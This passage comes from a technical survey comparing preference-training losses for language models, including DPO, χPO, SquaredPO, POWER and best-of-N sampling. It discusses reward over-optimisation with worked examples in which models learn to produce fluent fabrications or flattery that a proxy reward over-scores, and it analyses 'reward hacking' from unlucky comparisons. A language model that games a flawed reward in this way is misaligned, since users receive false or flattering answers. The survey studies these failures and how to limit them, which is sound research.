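for rewards between 0 and R. The first term falls with N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows with N. At the best N, the shortfall is of the order of ε^(2/3), and they show that best-of-N sampling cannot do better in general. This is worse than the rate ε that a chi-squared penalty achieves.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, is designed to sample from the plain chi-squared optimum, which gives each response the probability q(y) · max{(r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0}. It uses N samples to estimate λ. It then goes through fresh samples, accepting each with a probability proportional to (r̂(y) − λ)/β and rejecting any for which this value is negative. It returns the first response it accepts. Like χ²-RLHF, the method needs no KL term.

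On the fabrication example, best-of-N sampling gives:

| N | Share of fabrications | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.63 |
| 35 | 3.4% | 0.87 (peak) |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.90 |

On this prompt, the chi-squared optimum at β = 0.1 produces fabrications 2% of the time and has a true reward of 0.94. More samples only bring the method closer to that value. The method accepts about one sample in twenty, so 100 samples are nearly always enough. KL optima have a true reward of at most 0.41. The choice of β still matters, because the true reward of the chi-squared optimum falls to 0.67 at β = 0.01 and to −2 at β = 0.001.

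Huang and colleagues report the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy levelled off.

Their theory assumes bounded rewards, which excludes heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues partly address this for best-of-N sampling. Under their tail assumption and a structural condition on how responses relate to rewards, the proxy gain grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ), so the score cannot rise sharply at a small N. However, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the responses above a rising score threshold eventually become no better on average than the reference model's.

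### Implicit rewards

Most of these results concern an explicit reward model, whose scores exist before anyone optimises against them. In DPO the proxy reward is β log t, and this form alone rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The trained model's average implicit reward is β times its KL divergence, so it cannot be huge while the KL divergence is tiny. The implicit reward also has a light tail under the reference model. The density ratio t averages 1 under that model, so the probability that t is at least u is at most 1/u, and the probability that the implicit reward is at least x is at most exp(−x/β).

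For χPO, the implicit reward grows roughly in proportion to t, so the same argument limits the tail only to about β/x. Its loss can therefore represent heavy-tailed rewards that DPO's cannot, unless the developer bounds the implicit reward as the theory requires. We can learn little about ordinary over-optimisation from either fact, because a DPO model can still write a bad response 98% of the time.

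The correlated-proxy bound applies to any policy and any proxy with finite variance, including implicit rewards. But for a trained model the gain in true reward is simply

Σ p(y) r(y) − Σ q(y) r(y) = Σ q(y) (t(y) − 1) r(y),

the covariance between the density ratio and the true reward under the reference model. With a link function linear in t, assuming a positive correlation between the implicit and the true reward is the same as assuming that training helped. With DPO's logarithm it isn't even enough. At β = 0.2 in the fabrication example, log t has a correlation of 0.915 with the true reward, yet the covariance of t with the true reward is −0.87.

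## Experiments that compare divergences under long training

If the chi-squared penalty works as its theory predicts, χPO should degrade less than DPO when training runs long or β is small. Huang and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, and Pipano and colleagues later ran a similar test on a larger model and added SquaredPO. In both tests, DPO got much worse with more training, while the alternatives declined less or stayed level. However, neither test shows that an alternative's best score is higher than DPO's.

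### χPO and DPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, already fine-tuned to write summaries, on 92,900 comparisons from the TL;DR data. Each trained model then summarised 512 held-out posts, always taking the most likely next token. GPT-4o compared the results with the summaries in the dataset, in random order. The table gives the mean win rate at the end of training, its standard error over three seeds, and the link function that χPO used in each case.

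| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO | Link function of χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% | t^¼ + log t |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% | t + log t |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% | t^¼ + 0.1 log t |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% | t^¼ + 0.1 log t |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% | t^¼ + 0.1 log t |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% | t^¼ + 0.1 log t |

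After one epoch at β = 0.05, which Huang and colleagues regard as a standard setting for DPO, χPO and DPO differ by 0.7 points, well within the standard error of about 2.5. χPO leads by 5.8 points after two epochs and by 10 after four, both far more than chance would produce. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapses to 0.5%, which means that GPT-4o preferred the model's summary on two or three of 512 posts.

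χPO is not immune, since its win rate at β = 0.05 falls by 8.5 points between one epoch and four. At β = 0.005 it shows no decline, but it stays about 4 to 6 points below its own best. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, though the two values in the table differ only by a factor of ten.

They also measured win rates every 250 steps during two epochs of training. DPO peaked after about half an epoch, with large differences between seeds, and then declined. χPO improved smoothly and then levelled off. The table contains only results from the end of each run, so it probably understates how well DPO performs when a developer stops training early.

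The last column further complicates the comparison. For each setting, Huang and colleagues ran a small search over the exponent of t (¼ or 1) and the weight of the logarithm (0.1 or 1), neither of which is a parameter in DPO. The χPO results at β = 0.05 therefore come from three different losses as well as three lengths of training, and only the two-epoch result uses the link function in the published algorithm. The search may also have slightly inflated χPO's scores. If four equally good variants have scores with a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest-scoring one will on average score 1.3 points too high. That is more than χPO's lead after one epoch, but it cannot explain leads of 10 or 50 points.

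### SquaredPO, χPO and DPO on a larger model

Pipano and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained on preferences. They trained it on the same TL;DR comparisons for four epochs at β = 0.01 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. At three points during training, they sampled summaries of 512 held-out posts and had GPT-4 compare them with the starting model's summaries.

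| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

χPO and DPO rank in the same order after two and four epochs as in the earlier test, although this model is eight times as large and comes from another group. This supports the claim that χPO declines more slowly than DPO. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO was slightly but not significantly ahead of SquaredPO after the first epoch, and SquaredPO was ahead by a statistically significant margin from the second epoch on.

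However, no method clearly improved on the model it started from. The highest figure in the table, DPO's 51.8%, is less than two standard errors above 50%. A loss that left the model unchanged would score 50% after every epoch and look perfectly robust, and SquaredPO's results are hard to distinguish from that. SquaredPO did change some probabilities, as the displacement figures show, but the GPT-4 comparisons showed little difference between the summaries. The test can therefore identify losses that do damage over four epochs, but it provides little evidence about which losses teach the model anything.

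This was not true of the first test, where the opponents were the summaries in the dataset. χPO's 50% win rate there means that GPT-4o judged its summaries to be as good as the dataset's, which could be much better or worse than the starting model's. Huang and colleagues don't report the starting model's win rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

After four epochs, SquaredPO leads χPO by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. Pipano and colleagues tuned neither loss and mention no search over the exponent and weight that Huang and colleagues varied, so the lead could disappear with tuning. If the standard errors come from sampling repeatedly from one trained model, they also exclude variation between training runs.

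Pipano and colleagues also tested the models on two general instruction-following benchmarks after one epoch of training. GPT-4o judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquaredPO | 29.2 ± 0.4% | 24.5 ± 0.3% | 7.924 |
| χPO | 29.3 ± 0.6% | 24.3 ± 0.4% | 7.900 |
| DPO | 29.6 ± 0.4% | 24.8 ± 0.4% | 7.925 |

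These scores are practically equal, as one would expect, because the training data consisted only of summaries, while the benchmarks test many other skills. After one epoch, DPO had not yet declined even on summaries. Running the same benchmarks after four epochs would have shown whether the later damage extends beyond summarisation.

### What equal β compares

Both tests give every loss the same β, which, as explained earlier, does not mean the same strength. The table extends the earlier calculation of t f″(t), the change in implicit reward per unit of log probability as a multiple of β, to the link functions in these tests and to larger changes in probability. (Over a 50-token summary, a ratio of 10,000 means that each token has become 20% more likely.)

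| Link function | t = 0.0001 | t = 1 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: log t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| χPO: t + log t | 1 | 2 | 10,001 |
| χPO: t^¼ + log t | 1.03 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| χPO: t^¼ + 0.1 log t | 0.13 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| SquaredPO: (log t)/t | 102,000 | 1 | −0.0008 |

Four of the six results on Pythia use a χPO variant whose penalty on small changes at t = 1 is about a third of DPO's. In the published version of χPO, that penalty is twice DPO's. No single rescaling of β would make either version equivalent to DPO.

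These numbers may also help explain why χPO held up at β = 0.005, because a loss pushes on each response in proportion to them. The variant with the fourth root pushes about 20 times as hard on a response that has become 10,000 times more likely as on one that has become 10,000 times rarer. DPO pushes equally on both, so it keeps making rejected responses less likely even when they are already very rare. If this is what ruins long DPO runs, χPO's advantage may come partly from how it distributes the push across responses, as well as from pessimism about poorly covered responses. Neither experiment separates these two effects.

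When Huang and colleagues lowered the penalty strength β from 0.05 to 0.005, DPO's win rate after one epoch fell by 41 points, more than the gap between DPO and χPO at either value. Both values are low for summarisation. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for that task in the original DPO experiments, ten times the larger value here and 50 times the value in the test on Llama. DPO might decline much less over four epochs at β = 0.5 than it did at 0.05, but neither comparison includes such a run.

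A fairer comparison would tune β and the stopping point separately for each loss, with the same number of trial runs, choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and compare the winners on another. By the results available, the methods are about equal at their best:

| | Best DPO result | Best χPO result | Best SquaredPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, against dataset summaries | 55.8% | 56.5% | not tested |
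| Llama, against the starting model | 51.8% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

Small differences may still exist. These tests used 512 prompts, but when two models are nearly equal in quality, it takes about 10,000 for a win rate of 51% to be two standard errors above 50%.

Developers need to compare quality at equal KL divergence, not just the best scores, to find out whether a divergence changes the direction of training or only slows it down. Huang and colleagues found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β. They plotted win rate and KL divergence against training steps, but not against each other. If the two methods have the same win rate at the same KL divergence, χPO only slows training, and stopping DPO earlier would work as well. Gao and colleagues found this equivalence to early stopping for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. If χPO has the higher win rate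 at the same KL divergence, the shape of the penalty matters too, as the coverage argument implies when errors are concentrated on rare responses.

A loss function that limits the damage from overlong training would still be useful. Human judgements are expensive, so a developer may not notice when quality begins to fall, and a loss function whose model drops 8 points when trained too long is safer than one whose model drops 18. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared penalty was also easier to tune than KL, with a similar best result. χPO loses some of this convenience because it has two extra parameters.

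### Longer runs that helped, and other losses

Long training doesn't always harm DPO. In *RainbowPO* (2024), going from one epoch to three raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.0% to 43.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge and a standard error of about 1.4 points. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, it rose from 55.5% to 60.1%. The answers also became 15% longer, but the length correction should remove most of the effect of this on the win rate. In a study described earlier, DPO's win rate on the same benchmark, measured against a different opponent, fell sharply over five epochs. The number of epochs is therefore not enough to predict over-optimisation without also knowing the data, the learning rate and β.

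Wider benchmarks mostly compare losses that differ from DPO in something other than the divergence. Many include IPO, which declined least in the summarisation study by Rafailov and colleagues but has not generally outperformed DPO in ordinary use. In *RePO* (2025), IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4 to 8 points below DPO's in three of four settings and 2 points above it in the fourth. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with IPO and three other losses on writing product reviews in a user's style, and none of the four consistently outperformed DPO.

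The scores for such baselines depend heavily on who tuned them. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reprints results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which DPO has a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% and IPO has 46.8%. *RePO* reports the same length-controlled and raw win rates for DPO in one setting, so the experiment is probably the same, but its length-controlled figure for IPO is 40.6%. This 6-point difference for a single loss is larger than many of the gains that papers report for new losses.

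Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove this source of error by training Qwen 2.5 Instruct (1.5 billion parameters) with 20 losses, using the same code, data and settings. The task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and each loss had five runs at β = 0.1. DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average, and the best loss, ORPO, solved 53.9%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2%.

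The 20 losses in Li's study include IPO and EXO but not χPO, SquaredPO or Wang and colleagues' f-DPO, so the study doesn't test the divergence directly. It could also have missed moderate gains, since ORPO's lead of 4 points wasn't statistically significant. After fixing a bug that had made supervised training runs identical across seeds, Li repeated the comparison for only five algorithms. The study does show that rankings can change with model size. SimPO came last among five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Some of the change reflects how well the models followed the required answer format rather than their mathematical ability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise found that the ranking of DPO variants depended on the benchmark and on whether training began from a base model or a chat model.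 Tests of a divergence on one or two models therefore can't establish a general ranking.

### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running a database query or comparing a number with the solution. This reward contains few of the errors that cause over-optimisation, but models often get worse at solving a problem at least once in k attempts (measured by Pass@k), even as they get better at solving it on the first attempt. They concentrate on a few ways of answering and lose others that used to work.

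Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the usual direction of the KL penalty, which almost all work in this area uses unless it drops the penalty. They replaced it with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon. Before training, they separated out the problems that the starting model solved in most of eight attempts. They applied only the divergence penalty to these problems, using stored correct answers, and only the reward to the harder ones. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to write SQL database queries. Bird comes from the same source as the training problems, and Spider tests transfer to other databases. GRPO is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in this field, run here without a penalty. "Weight" is the strength of the penalty, the counterpart of β.

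| | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| KL, weight 0.01 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon, weight 0.01 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 80.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon, weight 0.2 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, the best Jensen-Shannon run beat KL by less than 3 points on either measure, while on Spider forward KL and Jensen-Shannon both did clearly better than KL. The difference was largest on mathematics, which this training did not include. Averaged over six test sets, the success rate over several attempts was 60.4% for the starting model, 48.5% after training with KL, 61.0% with forward KL and 60.2% with Jensen-Shannon.

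The penalty's weight matters here, as β does in preference training. At a weight of 0.01, Jensen-Shannon had a lower Pass@16 on Bird than KL, and it overtook KL only at 0.2. Li and colleagues also varied the weight for KL, which makes their comparison fairer than one at a single shared value. With a KL weight above 0.02, the model learned no more than it did without a penalty.

Which problems received the penalty mattered about as much as which divergence was used. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen-Shannon penalty to all problems, Pass@16 on Bird rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, but the success rate on a single attempt fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO. A forward KL penalty on stored correct answers has the same gradient as ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, so part of the benefit may come from rehearsing old solutions rather than from the choice of divergence.

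Like DPO, these experiments use a reward, a reference model and an f-divergence between the trained model and the reference, but they don't involve noisy comparisons, a fixed dataset or an unreliable proxy reward. Forward KL only weakly limits rare, high-scoring responses. This does little harm when a program has checked the score, but when the score comes from a reward model, the high score may be an error. Li and colleagues did not test chi-squared, so we can't use their results to argue for or against it for learned preferences.

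### Use in practice

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method for training on preferences and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. DPO has also been used to train large models. Pipano and colleagues cite Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, among the works that observed falling probabilities under DPO and related methods.

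Changing the divergence requires little new code, since both χPO and SquaredPO reuse an existing open-source DPO trainer and alter only the link function. But both needed numerical safeguards. SquaredPO divides by t, so Pipano and colleagues had to cap 1/t at e⁵⁰ to keep the loss finite when a response becomes extremely rare. For a developer who already stops DPO early, current evidence suggests that switching would add these complications and leave the best score about the same.

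## Remedies that do not change the divergence

The losses compared so far differ mainly in how they measure distance from the reference model. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) argue that staying close to that model is not enough, whichever measure is used. They prove that a single unlucky comparison can make DPO, IPO and χPO produce a clearly worse model than the best one available.

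### Unlucky comparisons

A response that appears in few comparisons can win or lose by luck. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two kinds of "reward hacking" that result. In Type I, a poor response wins by luck and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good response loses by luck and training makes it less likely.

Their examples have three responses, A, B and C. Each has a parameter θ between 0 and 1 and a probability proportional to exp(θ), so no response can be more than 2.72 times as likely as another. Of N comparisons, on average one sets A against C, and the rest set A against B. The chance of exactly one A–C comparison is at least 37%, and the worse response wins it 27% of the time. The bad luck therefore has a probability of about 10%, however large N is. It leads to these results:

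| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type I:** true reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Initial model | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| After training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Type II:** true reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Initial model | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The proof even assumes that training gets A and B exactly right. C appears in only one comparison, so the loss keeps falling as C moves in the direction that label favours. DPO and SimPO fail in both examples at every setting. χPO fails at any β up to 1/3 in the first example and up to 1 in the second.

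For IPO, the Type I proof uses another version, in which only A is good and the initial model is uniform. Training raises the true reward from 0.33 to 0.42, but the best attainable value is 0.58, so IPO achieves only part of the possible gain here.

Rashidinejad and Tian consider their examples stronger than the four-response case that Huang and colleagues built against DPO. In that case the good and bad responses never appear in the data, so gradient training receives no signal about either. In their examples, a comparison in the data pushes the model in the wrong direction. However, each response has its own parameter, so everything the model learns about C comes from one label. A language model would also learn about C from comparisons of similar responses.

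### When the data come from another model

Rashidinejad and Tian point out that these results do not contradict the guarantee for χPO, because the guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the data.

The Type I example confirms this. The initial model writes C 16% of the time, so among 1,000 pairs of its own responses, about 260 would compare C with A or B. With that many comparisons, C would have practically no chance of looking better than A. The dataset contains only about one such comparison, so it must have come from a source other than the initial model.

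The chi-squared penalty then measures distance from the initial model, but the error bound depends on distance from the responses in the data. The final policy's coverage coefficient is only 1.24 relative to the initial model but about 220 relative to those responses at N = 1,000, and the second figure grows in proportion to N. The error bound multiplies the square root of this second coefficient by ε, the typical reward error on the data, which shrinks as 1/√N. The product stays constant, so more data of the same kind do not help.

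χPO limits density ratios, which keeps a response rare if it is rare in the data because the reference model seldom generates it. The limit does not help when a response is rare in the data but the reference model generates it often.

A developer could make the assumption hold by first fine-tuning the initial model on the dataset's responses, as is common before DPO. But this can discard what the initial model did well. In the Type II example, the fine-tuned model would almost never produce C, the only good response.

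Uncertainty can also be based on the number of comparisons, regardless of who wrote the responses. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) computes an uncertainty for each response from how well comparisons connect it to the others, then multiplies the response's probability under DPO by exp(−uncertainty/β) and rescales. In a simulated gridworld, this raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609. The paper's language-model test used a simpler score and left accuracy on preference pairs at 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to about 0.67, so it is weak evidence about how the method performs on text. Counting comparisons also helps little when almost every response in a dataset appears only once.

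### POWER and dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian's own method, POWER, drops the reference model from the objective. Instead of a divergence, it uses a weighted entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many responses:

Σ p(y) r(y) − κ Σ u(y) p(y) log p(y).

Here κ sets the strength of the entropy term, and u(y) is a weight for each response, in practice 1 divided by its length in tokens. POWER maximises this objective against the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. With L for length, the resulting loss on a pair is

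−log σ( κ[(log p₊ + 1)/L₊ − (log p₋ + 1)/L₋] ) − νκ (log p₊)/L₊,

where ν sets the degree of pessimism. The first part resembles SimPO, and the second is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response.

The fine-tuning term solves the Type I example. Nearly all preferred responses in the data are A or B, and making C more likely makes them less likely. With 1,000 comparisons, ν = 0.01 is enough to outweigh the one misleading label. Adding a fine-tuning term to DPO gives the same protection, and Rashidinejad and Tian do not list that combination among the methods that fail this example. The term does not help in the Type II example, because C almost never appears among the preferred responses. POWER ends at a true reward of 0.33 there, as the other methods do.

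The guarantee for POWER compares it with policies that the dataset covers, whoever wrote the responses, and the shortfall against such a policy shrinks as 1/√N. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the length weights keep the entropy part of the bound to about 19, compared with about 12,000 for unweighted entropy.

To address Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian use dynamic labels. The label on a pair starts at the annotator's choice and drifts during training towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the model. For a pair with one comparison, this value is the model's current preference. The label drifts at the same speed for every pair, but a pair that appears often changes the model faster. The label on a rare pair therefore reaches the model's preference before the model has changed much.

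Their equations for a single pair have a simple long-run solution. Let w be the share of comparisons that y₁ won against y₂, and d the log of their probability ratio, which starts at d₀. Training ends where

d = d₀ + K(w − σ(d)),

with K proportional to how often the pair appears. If the model starts with no preference, it ends with these:

| K | y₁ won 75% of comparisons | y₁ won every comparison |
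|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 100 | 74% | 97% |

The rule depends only on how often a pair appears, so it reduces the influence of a correct label on a rare pair as much as that of a label that is wrong by chance. The analysis also treats each pair in isolation. In a language dataset nearly every pair appears once, so any difference between well-covered and poorly covered pairs must come from the model weights they share. Rashidinejad and Tian leave that case, and a joint analysis of both parts, to future work.

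### Results with own and foreign data

The tests of the full method, POWER-DL, used Llama-3-8B models in four settings. In two, the model had received only basic instruction tuning. The comparisons in these settings came from existing datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In the other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five or ten responses to each prompt from these datasets, and a reward model chose the best and the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4-Turbo.

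| | HelpSteer2, existing responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
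| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO trails DPO by 7 and 9 points on existing responses and roughly matches it on the model's own. This is the pattern one would expect if χPO depends on data from the reference model. But the weak initial models also had much more to learn from the existing datasets, and a strong penalty on large density ratios would hold them back even if every label were right. The settings differ in both respects, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

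POWER-DL had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four settings, and dynamic labels added 2 to 4 points in each. However, χPO beat POWER-DL on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, by 35.8% to 34.8% in the setting with HelpSteer2 prompts and the model's own responses. On the GSM8K maths problems, POWER-DL kept or improved the initial model's score, while SimPO sometimes lowered it considerably.

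These final scores show that POWER-DL produced better models, but not that it did so by avoiding over-optimisation, because they don't track performance over long training. POWER also differs from DPO in its length weighting and lack of a reference model, so SimPO is the closer comparison. The lead over SimPO is 3 to 6 points.

### Fine-tuning on preferred responses

Adding a fine-tuning term to DPO is an older idea. In 2024, Liu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, and Cen and colleagues, in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derived the term from pessimism. Both start from a game in which the policy maximises its KL-penalised reward and an adversary picks the least favourable reward function that fits the comparisons. Because comparisons determine only reward differences, the game scores the policy relative to a fixed baseline distribution b.

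Suppose that the adversary moves first and picks r. The policy replies with the KL-penalised optimum, which is worth β log Z − Σ b(y) r(y) relative to the baseline. Substituting r = β log t + β log Z leaves

−β Σ b(y) log t(y).

The adversary minimises this value, which requires a high average log probability for responses from b. If b is the distribution of preferred responses, the adversary's objective is the DPO loss plus a fine-tuning loss on those responses. If b is the reference model, the extra term is β times the forward KL divergence.

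Unlike the penalty behind DPO, the fine-tuning term appears in the loss itself. In the earlier example with an unseen response C, the DPO loss was the same whether A, B and C had probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% or 1%, 1% and 98%. The average log probability of the winners, A and B, is −0.69 in the first case and −4.61 in the second, so adding the fine-tuning term makes the loss higher in the second case.

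The derivation lets the adversary move first, whereas the guarantee is for a policy that moves first and must do well against every plausible reward. The two versions agree if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the averages of its members. Huang and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. On their four-response prompt, there is a probability of at least 6% that neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data. The two candidate rewards, the true one and the swapped one, then also give the responses in the data the same probability, so no weight on the fine-tuning term can separate them. At n = 10 and β = 0.1, the outcomes are:

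| | Baseline | Good | Bad | Filler | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary first, wrong candidate | 0.06 | below 0.01 | 0.94 | below 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Policy first | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | below 0.01 | 0.50 |

A policy that moves first hedges between the two candidate rewards and does better than χPO on this prompt at any β. If the set also contained their average, an adversary moving first would choose it, because the policy could then achieve a penalised gain over the baseline distribution of at most 0.15, compared with 0.41 under either candidate. The policy's reply would be the one in the bottom row.

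The same objection applies to POWER, whose derivation swaps the order of moves under a similar assumption. The two candidates also tie under the POWER loss on this prompt if all responses have the same length. If the worse candidate is chosen, the model's true reward is below 0.38 at every κ, while always giving the baseline response would earn 0.5.

The rewards that neural networks can represent do not generally form a convex set, so the guarantee does not carry over to them. However, the counterexample depends on a set containing only two rewards and on a tie being broken the wrong way, and a large network can probably approximate many averages of rewards. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, which are more relevant to practice, the fine-tuning term lowered DPO's length-controlled win rate in three of four settings and raised it by less than 2 points in the other.

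### Distilling reward models

Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, remove DPO's incentive to widen the gap on a single-label pair without limit. They replace the label with the score difference from a separately trained reward model r̂. The loss on a pair is

[β log t(y₁) − β log t(y₂) − (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))]².

If the reward model scores y₁ 1.1 higher than y₂, the target gap in log density ratio is 11 at β = 0.1. The target is finite, as in IPO, but still reflects how strong the preference is. The loss doesn't need labelled pairs, so developers can apply it to newly generated responses.

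Distillation copies the reward model's errors. Fisch and colleagues therefore use a set of reward models and choose pessimistically among them, and report better results when the preferences in the training data differ from those at test time. This protects against errors on which the models disagree, but if all the models were trained on judgements from raters who like flattery, all will score flattery highly. Rashidinejad and Tian cite experiments in which sets of reward models reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Huang and colleagues' objection about convexity applies here too, because the pessimistic choice lets the adversary move first.

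### Moving the reference model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. It either moves the reference weights slightly towards the trained model's at each step or replaces them with the trained model's weights at fixed intervals. The paper reports better dialogue and summaries than with DPO, and less decline when the model ends up far from its starting point.

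The exact theory gives no reason to expect that updating the reference model protects against over-optimisation. With a fixed reward, one round of training multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), up to rescaling. If the trained policy becomes the new reference model, a second round multiplies its probabilities by the same factor. After k rounds, the policy is optimal for a penalty coefficient of β/k, measured from the original model. In the example of fluent fabrications, at β = 1, the true reward would be 0.22 after one round, 0.37 after two and −0.77 after five. Any protection must therefore come from how training proceeds before it reaches these optima, and developers still need to decide when to stop.

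Updating the reference model would also undo the main advantage of χPO. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, χPO limits each density ratio to 11, but after a second round the limit relative to the original model rises to 121. From the second round on, the stored comparisons no longer come from the reference model, so χPO's guarantee does not apply.

### Comparisons on the model's own responses

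New comparisons between the trained model's responses correct the reward on the kinds of response it now tends to produce. In the fabrication example at β = 0.2, 58% of the trained model's responses are fabrications. Among 100 pairs of its responses, about 49 would contain one fabrication and one honest answer, and raters would mostly choose the honest one. Among 100 pairs from the reference model, the expected number of such pairs is 0.2.

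Timing matters because the model fabricates 99.5% of the time at β = 0.1, so only about one in 100 pairs of its responses would contain an honest answer. Pairing each new response with one from the reference model avoids this problem.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) shows that sampling from the trained model helps even without new labels, because the KL divergence can then be estimated on the model's own responses. The resulting guarantee requires the data to cover only policies within a limited divergence of the reference model, whereas DPO's requires coverage of all policies. The paper's hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's samples. In the example with an unseen response C, this penalty would detect a model that writes C 98% of the time, although no comparison mentions C. But because it is still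 a KL penalty, it penalises a rare response with a mistakenly high reward only lightly. Rashidinejad and Tian also object that the paper's case against DPO relies on events whose probability approaches zero.

Huang and colleagues agree that new feedback can reduce over-optimisation, but consider it too expensive or impractical in many settings. A guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy is easy to obtain when training uses both stored and new comparisons. Fully online methods need no coverage assumption, but they must explore, because raters cannot judge good responses that the model never generates. One such method reverses the sign of the fine-tuning term, which moves the model away from familiar responses. Its guarantee does not require convexity.

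New comparisons also help only as often as developers collect them. In the study of natural language feedback described earlier, updating a score-based proxy before each round did not prevent over-optimisation within the round. If the raters prefer flattery, collecting more comparisons will reinforce the error.

### Protection against bad labels

Some methods use a chi-squared divergence for another purpose, to guard against wrong labels. DPO-PRO, a 2025 variant of DPO, leaves the KL penalty unchanged. It assumes that the true share of raters who prefer a response lies within a small chi-squared divergence of the recorded share w, and it minimises the loss for the worst case. If the divergence is at most ρ, the true share lies within √(2ρw(1 − w)) of w. The worst case is the value closest to an even split, which gives these targets for ρ = 0.02:

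| Recorded share | Preference that minimises the worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 50% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 95% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

The method ignores weak preferences and moderates stronger ones. It has no effect on a pair with a single label and a recorded share of 100%, so it needs an estimate of how divided raters would be. Like DPO, it places no limit on responses that appear in no comparison.

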